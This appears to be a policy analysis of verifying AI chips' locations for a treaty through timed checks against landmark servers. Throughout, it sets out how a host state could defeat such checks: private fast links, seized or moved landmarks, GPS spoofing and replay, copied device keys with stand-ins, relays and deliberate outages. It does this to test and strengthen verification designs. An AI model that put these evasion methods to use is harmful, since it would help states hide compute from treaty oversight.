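At the speed of light in a vacuum, each millisecond of round-trip time allows a chip to be up to 150 km away. Under a limit of 2 milliseconds, a chip that answered instantly could pass from 200 km away by direct fibre, or from 300 km away at vacuum speed. If the landmark were in Gdansk, a chip in Kaliningrad, about 100 km away, would pass easily, because direct fibre would use 1 millisecond for the round trip and leave another for signing the answer. To exclude a chip at that distance, the verifier needs an answer in under about 0.67 milliseconds.

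The honest chip must be able to meet that limit too. Suppose that it is *D* km from the landmark by straight, ordinary fibre, and needs *p* milliseconds for signing and switching. Its round trip takes *D*/100 + *p* milliseconds. If the verifier sets the limit at exactly that, and cautiously assumes that a cheat's chip could sign in no time at all, the test excludes only places farther from the landmark than

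*R* = 1.5 × *D* + 150 × *p*.

If the honest chip is 20 km from the Gdansk landmark and needs 0.2 milliseconds to answer, *R* is 60 km and the test excludes Kaliningrad. If the chip is 50 km away and needs 0.3 milliseconds, *R* is 120 km, which is too large to exclude Kaliningrad. Cables also bend, and if the cable is 30% longer than the straight line, the factor of 1.5 becomes 1.95.

A landmark's position matters as much as its distance. Warsaw is about 280 km from both Gdansk and Kaliningrad, so even perfectly precise timing from a landmark there could not show which of the two cities a chip was in.

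A verifier that can't place landmarks inside a large country therefore learns little about sites in the interior. Suppose it surrounds a declared site with foreign landmarks, each 1,000 km away. Even with perfectly straight fibre cables and instant signing, a chip at the declared site would take 10 milliseconds to answer. If the host state had links that ran at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could answer just as quickly from up to 500 km away in any direction. The state would need fast links beyond its own borders to reach the full 500 km, so it might manage less in practice, but it would still have plenty of room to put the chip in a second data hall.

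A treaty may need to distinguish between two buildings 10 km apart in the same country. Even with a landmark inside the declared building, using a chip in the other building could add as little as about 0.07 milliseconds to the response time, which is how long a signal at vacuum speed takes to get there and back. The honest chip can take longer than that to answer, because the cheat's chip has to sign as well. But the test works only if the honest chip's answering time varies by less than 0.07 milliseconds and the cheat cannot save that much by signing faster. If signing normally takes half a millisecond, a cheat who made it 13% faster could hide the whole distance.

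When the computation is slow, timing cannot in practice reveal a short move. Tee and Happel warn that a cheat might shorten their 2.9-second fingerprinting run by improving the code or by running the chip above its rated speed (overclocking). Shortening the run by one part in 43,000 would hide a move of 10 km.

Scher and Thiergart describe timed location tracking as relatively imprecise, which is fair for landmarks on the public internet. A landmark in the same building as the chips, connected by a short dedicated cable, could be much more precise, but the verifier would then have to trust a device on the host state's territory.

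### Tokyo, Shanghai and Nanjing

In a worked example from IAPS, a landmark in Osaka measures a round trip of 9.33 milliseconds to a chip in Tokyo. The example then supposes that a Japanese company buys the chip and resells it to a restricted Chinese firm, which installs it in Shanghai. The Osaka landmark now measures 48.48 milliseconds. At fibre speed, the chip could be up to 4,848 km away, so the verifier can't rule out China and has reason to investigate.

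The test is harder than the wide gap between the two times suggests. A verifier who knew only those figures might choose a limit of 20 milliseconds, which would separate the two cities on the public internet, but a chip in Shanghai could still pass over a good private line. Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, and a round trip through a straight fibre would take 13.6 milliseconds.

A limit of 10 milliseconds would rule out any ordinary fibre link from Shanghai and still accept the Tokyo chip. A signal from Shanghai at vacuum speed would need 9.1 milliseconds, leaving less than one for everything else, and the cheat would need a radio link across the East China Sea. A tight limit is therefore probably good enough in practice to tell Tokyo from Shanghai. The verifier could improve the test by putting a landmark in Tokyo. Tokyo and Osaka are only about 400 km apart, so more than half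 of the honest chip's 9.33 milliseconds comes from detours and equipment, and a nearby landmark would remove most of that delay.

Now suppose the declared site is in Nanjing and the hidden one is in Shanghai, about 270 km away. Shanghai is closer to Osaka, so a chip there could meet any time limit that an honest chip in Nanjing could meet. The Osaka landmark therefore cannot show that the chip is in Nanjing rather than Shanghai. To tell the two sites apart, the verifier would need a landmark near Nanjing. China would have to accept that landmark, and the verifier would have to decide whether to trust it.

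### What strict limits cost honest operators

A time limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum is safe against private lines, but IAPS thought after its trials that honest chips might fail it more than half the time. This matters less if the cause is temporary congestion, because the verifier can try again. One fast answer proves that the chip was nearby at that moment, and extra attempts don't help a distant chip, because its signal can't travel faster than light. If congestion makes an honest chip miss half of its attempts at random, it will miss ten in a row less than once in a thousand times.

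*Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2018) describes a check in which three computers at known places surround the claimed location and compare their delays to the client with the delays between themselves. In an experiment over ordinary internet connections, increasing the rounds of measurement from 10 to 600 reduced the share of clients inside the triangle that were wrongly rejected from 4.1% to 2.0%, and the share of those outside that were wrongly accepted from 2.1% to 1.0%. The clients inside were not too close to the triangle's edges, and nobody was using a private line to cheat, so these error rates don't apply to a host state.

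Repeating the measurement doesn't help if the cable takes a permanent detour. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a 2024 blog post, works through the case of South Korea. A landmark in Seoul is about 390 km from China across the Yellow Sea, so a chip's reply must arrive within 2.6 milliseconds to rule out China. The limit for North Korea, 38 km away, is 0.25 milliseconds. But the typical round trip between Microsoft's data centres in the centre and south of the country was 10 milliseconds, long enough for light in a vacuum to reach a chip 1,500 km away and return. A chip that really was in the south would keep failing both tests on that connection.

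The same post shows that the problem grows quickly on poor connections. It assumes that a signal takes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times as long as in straight fibre. A chip must then be within 100 km of the landmark to respond within 6 milliseconds, but a response in that time rules out only places more than 900 km away.

One way to reduce false alarms is to correct for congestion. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* proposes timing an ordinary ping to the chip's declared address as well as the signed check, and treating the difference as a sign of extra distance. Congestion would slow both and so cancel out. But a host state can hide up to 300 km of extra distance by delaying the ping by 2 milliseconds and sending the signed check at full speed. To guard against this, the post suggests comparing the ping with others to nearby addresses, though in a treaty case the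 host state may control those connections as well.

A verifier can safely use such comparisons to decide that a late answer probably has an innocent cause. It shouldn't subtract the delay and count the answer as a pass, because the host state would control the size of the correction.

The better solution is to place a landmark close to the chips and connect it to them by a direct cable. This shortens the signal's path and reduces how far a chip could be from its declared location without being detected. IAPS warns that this raises the cost, since the verifier would need landmarks at several places in each city of interest.

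### Results from rented processors

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports a June 2026 test that shows what timing can achieve with public landmarks and a cooperative host. The test ran on a rented processor that the provider said was in Sofia. It obtained round-trip times for 30 of 48 landmarks, and the smallest circle bounding the processor's possible location had a radius of 3,168 km. These times ruled out nine false locations, including New York, Mumbai and Tokyo, but not Reykjavik.

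A second measurement used many more landmarks and was far more precise. For a B200, a recent Nvidia data-centre chip, 168 usable readings placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and excluded all 11 decoy locations. The nearest landmark received an answer in 0.79 milliseconds. An older V100 had no honest landmark that close, and the readings placed it only within 270 km of its claimed site, though they also excluded all 11 decoys.

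The paper calculates its circles using the speed of light in fibre, which it describes as conservative. That is reasonable for checking a commercial cloud provider, but against a host state the verifier would have to enlarge every circle by half. The circle around the landmark nearest the B200 would grow from 79 km to about 118 km, and the tightest circle for the V100 from 298 km to about 447 km.

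The hosts also did not try to cheat. The first trial's decoys were mostly on other continents, whereas a treaty verifier would want to exclude another data hall in the same province. The timed answers for the B200 came from an open network port on the machine, not from the chip. The paper relies on a separate fingerprint of the chip to rule out a stand-in, but a cheat could answer the port in one place and run the fingerprint test in another unless the verifier timed both together. The results are still encouraging evidence that dense landmarks make timing much more precise.

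### Slowing or cutting the line

The host state can't make an answer arrive earlier than physics allows, but it can delay or block one and then blame congestion, a damaged cable or an attack on its networks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* concedes that a host with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the test.

Something similar has happened in arms control. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile-testing site near Severodvinsk released radiation. Several Russian stations in the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which had not entered into force, then stopped sending data. Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reported that seven Russian stations detect radioactive particles or gases. Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, reported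 that five monitoring stations had gone offline.

Russian officials told the treaty organisation that the stations had "communication and network issues". According to The Moscow Times (2019), Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov then said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the organisation's business. William Tobey, a former American nuclear official, called the timing "at least an odd coincidence". The Stimson Center reports that two of the stations soon came back online and began sending the data they had missed, and that the head of the treaty organisation praised Russia's "excellent cooperation".

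Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) points out that independent detectors are unlikely to fail at the same time. If each of seven stations were down 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, exactly five would be down together on about one day in 170,000. The failures therefore probably had a common cause, but a single accidental fault can also take down several stations that share a network. The low odds can't distinguish a broken connection from an order from Moscow.

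An outage does more lasting damage to timed chip checks than to radiation monitoring. A radiation monitor can store its readings and send them when the line is restored, but a timed check has nothing to store, because its evidence is how quickly the chip answers a challenge.

Even a small allowance for faults could give the host state a useful gap in monitoring. If an agreement tolerates 5% of checks failing over a year, the state can keep its connections working for 347 days and cut them for the other 18. That might be long enough to use the chips elsewhere and bring them back.

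A state that wants to move only some of its chips could try to hide them among ordinary failures. Suppose it has declared 10,000 chips, and random congestion makes 5% of them miss each day's check. If it moves 300 of them to a hidden site too far away to pass, the daily number of failures would rise from about 500 to about 785. The verifier would learn more from which chips fail. A chip that stayed in place would miss five days in a row about three times in ten million, so the verifier would expect almost none of those chips to do so, while all 300 of the moved chips would. To hide them, the state would need a lasting fault that affected whole racks, such as a broken switch, which inspectors could ask to see.

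Slowing traffic may be more useful to the state than cutting it. Added delay cannot produce a false pass under a given limit, but it can lead the parties to raise the limit. Suppose an agreement starts with a limit of 0.67 milliseconds, and the host state quietly slows traffic to its honest chips so that many of them exceed it. Their operators complain, the verifier spends months investigating false alarms, and the parties agree to raise the limit to 2 milliseconds. This increases the radius within which a chip can pass from 100 km to 300 km, and makes the area nine times larger. The state can then stop slowing the traffic, move the chips to a hidden site, and connect it by a private line.

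The verifier can make this harder by establishing the connection before setting the time limit. If engineers from both sides lay a dedicated cable between the landmark and the hall, measure its delay and record its length, ordinary internet congestion is no longer a plausible excuse. A second cable on a different route would make accidental outages rarer, so losing both at once would be more suspicious. These measures can remove some of the innocent explanations for a missing answer, but the host state could still cut both cables and cite an urgent security threat.

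## Control of the reference points: landmark servers and satellite signals

The second premise is that the landmark server is where the verifier believes it is and that its reports are true. A host state threatens this premise far more than a smuggler does, because the landmarks that would provide the strongest evidence have to be on the state's own territory.

### Why landmarks end up on the host state's soil

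IAPS describes a conflict between precision and security but does not resolve it. Many landmarks around an area of interest might allow verification of a chip's location down to a single data centre. But landmarks inside China would be within "striking distance" of the People's Liberation Army, whose agents could gain access to the servers.

Location checks can lose nearly all their precision if the landmarks are kept abroad. Suppose the United States is the host state, China is the verifier, and the declared chips are in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. The nearest foreign soil is in Canada, about 450 km away. Even if the fibre ran straight and signing took no time, a landmark at Fort Erie, across the river from Buffalo, could show only that a chip was within 675 km of it, because the host state might have a link faster than fibre. A circle of that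 radius contains all of New York State, Pennsylvania and Ohio. China would also have to trust a server in a country closely allied with the United States.

More accurate schemes rely on landmarks near the target. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a method for checking where cloud providers run their customers' programs, uses landmarks around the declared area and can locate a program to within 22.1 km when the provider lies, which is too coarse to distinguish two data halls 10 km apart. *GeoFINDR* also draws on RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices that volunteers host, and a state could volunteer to host some of them.

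The triangle method that Abdou and van Oorschot describe can't locate a client within the triangle, and the smallest triangle in their tests had the same area as a circle with a radius of 100 km. To narrow the area to one city, the verifier would need three trustworthy computers in the suburbs. Their clocks would also have to be synchronized, because the method times messages that leave one computer and arrive at another. A landmark that times its own round trips avoids this problem because it only measures a short interval. If its clock ran fast by ten parts in a million, the error over a millisecond would be only 10 billionths of a second, or about 1.5 metres of distance.

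### Seizing, moving, imitating and pressuring

A state that seizes a landmark no longer needs a fast private line. It can have the landmark sign a report that a chip answered in 0.3 milliseconds when the chip is 1,000 km away and took 12 milliseconds. IAPS thinks forging readings might be a more reliable way to cheat than tampering with network traffic, because congestion can't disturb forged readings. Physical access makes a landmark easier to seize, since it allows attacks on the machine's memory that are impossible from a distance.

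Moving a landmark can work just as well as breaking into it. Akand, Safavi-Naini and colleagues analyse this attack in *Privacy-preserving Proof-of-Location With Security Against Geo-tampering*, where the landmarks are wireless access points that certify who is nearby. The attacker carries an access point to another room without altering its hardware or software, and it keeps issuing valid certificates that name the old room. A host state could likewise move a landmark to the hidden data hall along with the chips. The landmark would still answer quickly, with genuine signatures and correct times.

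Akand and colleagues detect moved access points by having neighbouring access points measure the distances between them and comparing the results with a stored map. The method works with high probability if at least three access points in the group have not moved. They simulated 15 access points in a 50 by 25 metre office, where radio signals give distances to within a metre or two. Internet landmarks cannot measure distances that precisely. A host state might also move the whole group while keeping the spacing the same, leaving no unmoved neighbours to compare against.

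Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a related idea from Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida, in which computers regularly contact their neighbours and detect if one has gone. Tehranipoor accepts that this shows only that the machines are together, not where they are.

The verifier also cannot determine a landmark's position by timing signals between it and servers abroad. If those servers could place the landmark to within 10 km, they could place the chip just as precisely, and the landmark would be unnecessary. Someone the verifier trusts must visit the site, survey the landmark's position and attach the landmark to something hard to move. After that, the verifier needs evidence that the landmark has stayed there.

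When the chip does the timing, an operator could deceive it by impersonating the landmark servers. Scott Best of the chip-security firm Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that an operator could put a system in a private data centre and impersonate every Google server it tries to contact. The chip would then wrongly calculate that it was 5 milliseconds from a Google server. Best's remedy is to authenticate the traffic so that the chip accepts answers only from a server holding the right key. Authentication would matter for any treaty that let chips measure their own distance and report only an approximate area. Impersonation is less effective when the landmark does the timing, because the verifier can insist on a report signed by the genuine landmark. In both cases, the protection lasts only as long as the landmark's key stays secret.

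The host state may also put pressure on whoever runs the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that chip manufacturers such as Nvidia or AMD set up the network. That makes sense for American export controls, but under a treaty China could hardly rely on an American firm's servers to verify chips in Virginia. Washington might also worry about a company that wants to sell in China and rents space in Chinese data centres. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, the chip's exporter or user starts each check by contacting the nearest landmark. Under a treaty, the verifier should choose the landmark and the time of the check, because otherwise the host state could direct every check to the one server it has corrupted.

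### Outvoting dishonest landmarks

If only some landmarks give false readings, readings from the others may be able to correct them. IAPS cites a warning in *ReliableBox* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) that an attacker who manipulates a third of the landmarks can shift the estimated location by about 700 km.

ReliableBox checks that a cloud provider keeps backup copies of data in the places it has promised. *PoTR*, by Correia, Prates and colleagues, explains that several remote auditors time a challenge to the storage server. An enclave, a protected area inside the server's Intel processor, times its own share of the work. Subtracting the enclave's time from each auditor's time leaves the network delay, and the delays to the different auditors give an estimate of the server's position.

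The 700 km figure is therefore how far an estimate moved in one cloud-storage system, and doesn't limit what dishonest landmarks can do elsewhere. IAPS notes that the effect depends on how many landmarks there are, how many of them the cheat controls and how much they falsify. One dishonest landmark may be enough to defeat a strict distance limit. If it stands beside the declared hall and reports a very fast answer, honest landmarks abroad won't contradict it, because their circles are large enough to contain both the declared hall and the hidden one.

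Correia and colleagues point out that the server's owner can also interfere with the clock on which ReliableBox's enclave depends, a weakness that a treaty scheme should avoid. They call ReliableBox deprecated because Intel removed trusted time from its Linux software for enclaves in 2020. If a host state made the enclave overstate its processing time by 2 milliseconds, the calculated network delay would shrink by the same amount, and the server could be 200 km of fibre farther away than it appeared.

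BFT-PoLoc, a blockchain scheme from Sheng and colleagues, was designed to work even when some landmarks report false readings. ("BFT" is a play on "Byzantine fault tolerant", the term for systems that keep working when some members behave arbitrarily badly.) Each landmark times the computer under test, and its reading limits how far that computer could be from its claimed position in each direction. If every landmark were reliable, the verifier could use the tightest limit. But a landmark controlled by the cheat will report a limit that is too tight, so the scheme discards a fixed share of the tightest limits in each direction and uses the tightest of those that remain. With ten landmarks and a share of 30%, it discards three limits in each direction.

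Sheng and colleagues prove that the true position can't be farther from the claimed one than the scheme's result allows, as long as the share of dishonest landmarks stays below what the scheme allows for and the honest landmarks' distance limits are sound. The result is less precise because the scheme discards honest readings along with false ones. In practice it tolerates few dishonest landmarks, and its error rate was 12% when 2% of them were dishonest. The reported accuracy of over 95% with any honest majority applies only to the calibration stage, in which the landmarks estimate how internet delay relates to distance.

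The scheme might tolerate up to 10% if it ignored a 60-degree wedge around the direction in which the position is least certain. Ignoring that wedge may be acceptable when the cheats are scattered blockchain users, but a host state that knew the landmarks' locations could work out which wedge the scheme would ignore and build its hidden data hall there.

The proof also assumes that the dishonest landmarks are spread at random. Suppose 450 landmarks take part, and the only 10 near the declared site (2.2% of the total) are inside the host state, which controls them all. If the verifier discards the nine tightest limits, or 2%, the remaining dishonest landmark determines the result and the chip appears to be at the declared site. If the verifier discards ten, it removes the false readings, but also every landmark close enough to distinguish the declared hall from the hidden one. Adding 1,000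 landmarks in other countries wouldn't help.

Location checks depend on at least one nearby landmark being outside the host state's control. Three landmark servers beside the data center, one each belonging to the verifier, a neutral country and the host state, would be more useful than 30 that all depend on the host state's telecom regulator. If the chips had to answer all three quickly to pass, the host state would have to compromise the verifier's own server to fake a pass.

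The neutral box would also protect the host state. A verifier that wanted a pretext for leaving the agreement could program its landmark to report that chips had answered late when they had not. If the neutral box had timed the same answers and recorded them as prompt, the other parties would have reason to doubt the accusation.

### Keeping a landmark out of reach

The most precise remedy is a sealed box that the verifier owns, placed in or next to the declared hall. The International Atomic Energy Agency already leaves cameras in tamper-indicating containers at nuclear sites. For remote inspections of data centres, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that each camera should be in view of another, so that interference with one appears on the other's recording. The same arrangement could watch a landmark and show whether anyone had moved it. The host state could still cut the box's power or its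 connection, or claim that the building had to be evacuated and use the gap to work on it. A box that stops reporting should therefore lose its status as a trusted landmark until inspectors have examined it. (How far either side can trust a sealed box's electronics is a separate problem.)

An embassy would give the landmark legal protection, because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars the host state's agents from entering a mission without the consent of its head. But data centres are often outside the capital cities where embassies are located. Guiyang, a major Chinese data-centre hub, is about 1,700 km from Beijing. A landmark at an embassy in Beijing could at best show that a chip in Guiyang was within about 2,600 km of Beijing, an area that includes most of China.

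Landmark servers in consulates would fill some of the gaps, although the legal protection of consulates is weaker than that of embassies and the host state can close them. In July 2020 the United States ordered China to close its consulate in Houston, and China responded by closing the American consulate in Chengdu. The host state also controls the cables outside the building and can slow traffic enough to make the landmark useless.

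Avellar and Grunewald propose a different use for embassies. Officials would pick chips at random from a registry and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office. For export control, this is good evidence that a chip is in the right country, but it is much weaker evidence for a treaty, because a truck averaging 70 km an hour could bring a chip 1,680 km in 24 hours, far enough to come from a hidden hall in another province.

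Landmarks just across a border are easier to arrange, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of them near countries where diversion is likely. They are most useful for sites near the border. A hall 30 km from a foreign landmark, with straight fibre and very fast signing, could be shown to be within about 45 km of it. A host state could avoid this precision simply by putting its declared halls in the interior, so the treaty would need to restrict where they may be. The neighbour also has to resist pressure from the host state, which may be its largest trading partner or its main supplier of gas.

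A satellite that timed the answers itself would be beyond the reach of the host state's police. It would also remove the advantage of a faster line, because radio signals to and from the satellite already travel in nearly straight lines at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. If the satellite were 550 km up, above a point 500 km to one side of the declared hall, moving the chip 10 km farther from that point would add about 45 microseconds (millionths of a second) to the round trip. A chip at a hidden site would be closer to the satellite than the declared hall on some passes and farther away on others, when its answers would arrive too late.

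As with a landmark inside the building, a cheat who saved 45 microseconds on signing would hide the move. The host state could also keep the dish at the declared hall and connect it by cable to chips somewhere else, so the time limit would have to be short enough to rule out that cable too. It could also jam the signal or refuse the dish a radio licence. IAPS mentioned that signals could be timed through dedicated dishes at data centres, but knew of no system that did this.

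### Satellite positioning

GPS and similar systems provide signals worldwide from satellites the host state may not control, but the host state can still interfere with the signals that reach a chip's antenna. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to calculate its own position and the error in its clock. Unlike in a timed challenge, the receiver sends no reply, so the system has no way to check its location. A chip that signs its GPS position therefore proves only that it received signals consistent with that position.

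Satellite positioning is accurate to about 3 metres under good conditions, far better than timing over the internet, but the signals are hard to receive in data centres. They are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, and IAPS doubts that they would consistently get through the metal and radio interference around the chips. A roof antenna cabled to the chips could solve this, but the measured position would be the antenna's rather than the chips', and the verifier would have to trust whoever installed the cable.

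Faking civilian GPS signals is cheap. IAPS cites one demonstration that cost about $200, and another in which University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. Fraudsters use such methods too. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) gives the example of "ghost drivers", whom ride-hailing apps assign to passengers based on false positions. A host state could fake GPS signals inside a shielded hall with a weak transmitter, and nobody outside would detect it.

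States also interfere with satellite navigation over whole regions. Sweden's transport agency received 733 reports from aircraft of interference between January and late August 2025, up from 55 in the whole of 2023, and traced the source to Russian territory. A host state can use interference on this scale to disable the receivers at its data halls, then blame a neighbour or say that it is defending the area against drones.

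Assigning blame can be difficult. In August 2025, a plane carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, reportedly lost satellite navigation as it approached Plovdiv, Bulgaria. Bulgarian authorities suspected Russia, which denied responsibility. The tracking service Flightradar24 then reported that the plane's transmissions had shown good signal quality throughout the flight.

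Authenticated signals make some of these attacks harder. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, but a host state is unlikely to accept a rival's military equipment in its data halls, and the rival is unlikely to hand it over. The European Union's Galileo system has offered authentication to civilians since July 2025. Each satellite sends a short code calculated from its navigation message with a secret key, then reveals the key some seconds later so that the receiver can check that the message came from Galileo. A forger who invents satellite positions will fail, because the key needed to calculate a matching code is still secret when the receiver gets the message.

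Galileo's check authenticates the content of a message but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. A cheat can therefore relay genuine messages with small delays and still pass the check. The simplest way is to receive the real signals with an antenna at the declared hall and rebroadcast them at the hidden one. If the halls are 10 km apart, the fibre between them delays every satellite's signal by the same 50 microseconds. The receiver treats a delay common to all the satellites as an error in its own clock, corrects the clock and reports the position of the antenna at the declared hall. IAPS notes that even encrypted signals might be open to this kind of replay.

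The receiver could detect the delay if it had an accurate enough independent clock. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by one part in a million is off by 50 microseconds after 50 seconds, so the verifier would need a much better one, such as a small atomic clock, set by a trusted source and sealed against tampering by the host state. The verifier would then have to protect another device on the host state's territory, and could just as well protect a landmark server instead.

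## Control of the chip: stolen keys, stand-ins and relays

The third premise is that only the named chip can give the answer. Suppose a host state has agreed to everything the verifier could ask for on the network side. The verifier's landmark server sits in the same building as 10,000 declared chips, a short dedicated cable connects them, and the time limit assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. The state copies the device keys from 1,000 of the chips, loads the copies into a few small computers in the building, and drives those chips to an undeclared site 400 km away.

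When the landmark challenges one of the missing chips, a stand-in in the hall signs the random number with that chip's key and returns it. The signature is valid, the answer arrives on time, and the landmark's clock and position are correct, so the check passes even though the chip is elsewhere.

A shorter time limit or more landmarks wouldn't expose the stand-in. It may even answer faster than the chip would, since it has no other work to run. The verifier will also never see the same key answering from two places, because the hidden chip can train models without answering challenges.

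Without a copy of the key, the state could try a relay, in which a device in the hall forwards each challenge to the real chip and passes back the answer. The round trip to a hidden site 400 km away takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A tight limit on response time would expose this delay, though no such limit can detect a copied key.

### Why a state might get the key out

The owner of an AI chip also owns the hardware that stores its key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, describes a key fused onto the chip and circuits that use it to verify the chip's identity. A designer can make such a key slow and expensive to read, but can't deny physical access to a state that has bought the chip. The state can spend years trying to extract the key and sacrifice some of its thousands of identical chips for practice.

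The state wants to keep using the chips, so it can't destroy every one to read its key. It needs either a method that leaves the chip working or a weakness that it can find by destroying a few chips and that all the others share. This makes the task harder than a single laboratory success would suggest. Tee and Happel nevertheless think that somebody with physical access and specialised laboratory instruments might be able to extract the keys, so they looked for a way to identify chips without relying on keys.

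Nvidia didn't design its protection for this kind of attacker. Its attestation service is part of confidential computing, a set of features that protect a customer's data during processing, even from whoever runs the server's software. Tee and Happel cite the white paper's section on threats as evidence that these features are not meant to resist advanced attacks by adversaries with physical access. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of unofficial technical notes, lists opening the chip's package and probing the memory inside as out of scope.

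That limit makes sense for a product that protects a bank's data in a rented data centre, where the provider has little reason to take its own machines apart. But Nvidia's location software uses the chips' confidential computing features, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, so it has the same limit.

Outsiders also have difficulty judging how good the protection is. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together "fragmented and incomplete information" because only one component, the driver module in the server's operating system, is open source. For parts that experiments couldn't reach, the paper offers informed speculation. A treaty party can't get much assurance from a design it has to guess at, and a state with a good laboratory and plenty of chips may learn more about that design than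 the verifier knows.

Recent research shows that attestation keys can be stolen from the processors that work alongside AI chips. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted them from Intel servers that had fully trusted status at the time. Their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a set-up. With the keys, they could sign false reports that passed as genuine. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran work on an AI chip outside the protections that the attestation was supposed to guarantee.

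Chuang and colleagues showed that a valid attestation can come from a machine other than the one presenting it. They took the keys from Intel's processors, not Nvidia's chips, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can copy an Nvidia device key. A state could always have afforded the attack at $170,000, but at $1,000 a smuggler can afford it too. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the underlying weakness in existing processors with an update, and both Intel and AMD regard attacks of this kind as out of scope.

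Better hardware is possible but would take years to arrive. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that new AI chips with stronger protection would take at least two years. A separate secure processor, sealed in with an existing chip, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as a problem that needs more research.

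### The government behind the chip designer

A host state may not need a laboratory if it can give orders to the company that certifies the keys. The verifier accepts a chip's public key because the chip's designer has signed a certificate for it. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this as a chain of trust, in which each link authenticates the next and the root authority must be trusted without further proof. For an Nvidia chip, the chain leads back to Nvidia, which also signs the chip's firmware.

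If the declared chips are in Virginia, the United States is the host state and Nvidia is within its jurisdiction. Washington could order the company to certify keys for a rack of stand-ins under the names of real chips, or to sign firmware that lets a chip pass its secrets to another machine. It is unclear whether American law allows such an order. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on the question. A government that had decided to break a treaty might also put pressure on the company less publicly.

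China would be in the same position with chips from Huawei. Under a treaty, each country could therefore be asked to accept certificates from a company that the other government can command.

Certificates are better evidence when the host state has no power over the chip's designer. If Nvidia's chips are in China, China can't order Nvidia to certify a stand-in. But China might worry that the US could have Nvidia certify a second key for a chip in Guiyang, then use that key to answer the chip's challenge from a place that would incriminate China. China would then have as little reason to trust a failed check on its own chips as a passed check on chips in Virginia.

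The parties could reduce both risks by recording each chip's public key when inspectors first examine the chip, and refusing any key certified later. This wouldn't help if the designer had kept copies of the matching private keys or built in a hidden way to read them. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips with stronger security would need extensive testing, partly so that all parties could trust that nobody had planted such a backdoor.

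### Distance bounding

Cryptographers studied relays long before anyone wanted to track AI chips. Someone who can pass messages between a till and a payment card in another person's pocket may be able to pay with that card. One standard for contactless cards lets a card extend its reply time to as much as 4.949 seconds, which is long enough to relay the exchange across thousands of kilometres.

Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed a countermeasure in 1993. They called it distance bounding, and it measures only the fastest part of the exchange:

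1. The device picks a string of secret random bits and commits to them, which means sending them in a sealed form that it can open later but can't change.
2. The verifier sends one random bit. The device immediately sends it back, flipped if its next secret bit is 1 and unchanged if it is 0. The verifier times the reply, and they repeat this many times.
3. The device opens the commitment and signs a record of the whole exchange.

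A distant device can appear close only by sending each reply before the challenge reaches it, so it has to guess. Each guess has a one in two chance of being right, so the chance of passing 32 rounds is about one in four billion.

The advantage for chip location is that the measured time no longer includes the slow signature. If the verifier allows half a millisecond for signing, a cheat that signs instantly could be up to 75 km farther away than the verifier calculates. With a dedicated circuit that flips a bit in 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), that error would be at most 3 metres. The chip would need such a circuit, and the landmark would need a direct cable to it, because ordinary network equipment adds much longer and less predictable delays.

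The literature on distance bounding distinguishes three ways to cheat. In "distance fraud", the device that holds the key replies early to appear closer than it is. In "mafia fraud", somebody relays the answers of an honest device without its cooperation, as with the payment card. In "terrorist fraud", the device's owner helps an accomplice near the verifier pass the test without handing over the key.

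*Distance-bounding proof of knowledge protocols to avoid terrorist fraud attacks* (Bussard and Bagga, 2004) explains that Brands and Chaum designed their protocol to stop mafia fraud and left terrorist fraud as an open problem. The protocol doesn't stop terrorist fraud because the distant device can tell an accomplice its secret bits in advance, let the accomplice give the quick replies, and sign the record afterwards with no time limit.

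Bussard and Bagga proposed an extension to stop this too. Such defences usually tie the quick replies to the long-term key, so that an accomplice who knows enough to give the replies can also work out the key. That would deter an employee who might lend a colleague a door pass for an evening but wouldn't give it away for good, but not a host state, which owns both the chip and the stand-in and wouldn't mind both having the key.

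Distance bounding therefore protects against a state only as well as the chip can keep secrets from its owner. It may even require more of the chip than an ordinary signed challenge does. The state has to extract the key to beat a signed challenge with a stand-in, but it could beat the 1993 protocol just by making the chip reveal its secret bits before each test. Altered firmware could do this without extracting the key.

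### What no timing scheme can do

*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that no exchange of ordinary messages can securely establish a device's position if several attackers work together and position is the only thing that identifies the device. This result gives reason to doubt that a cleverer protocol will solve the problem.

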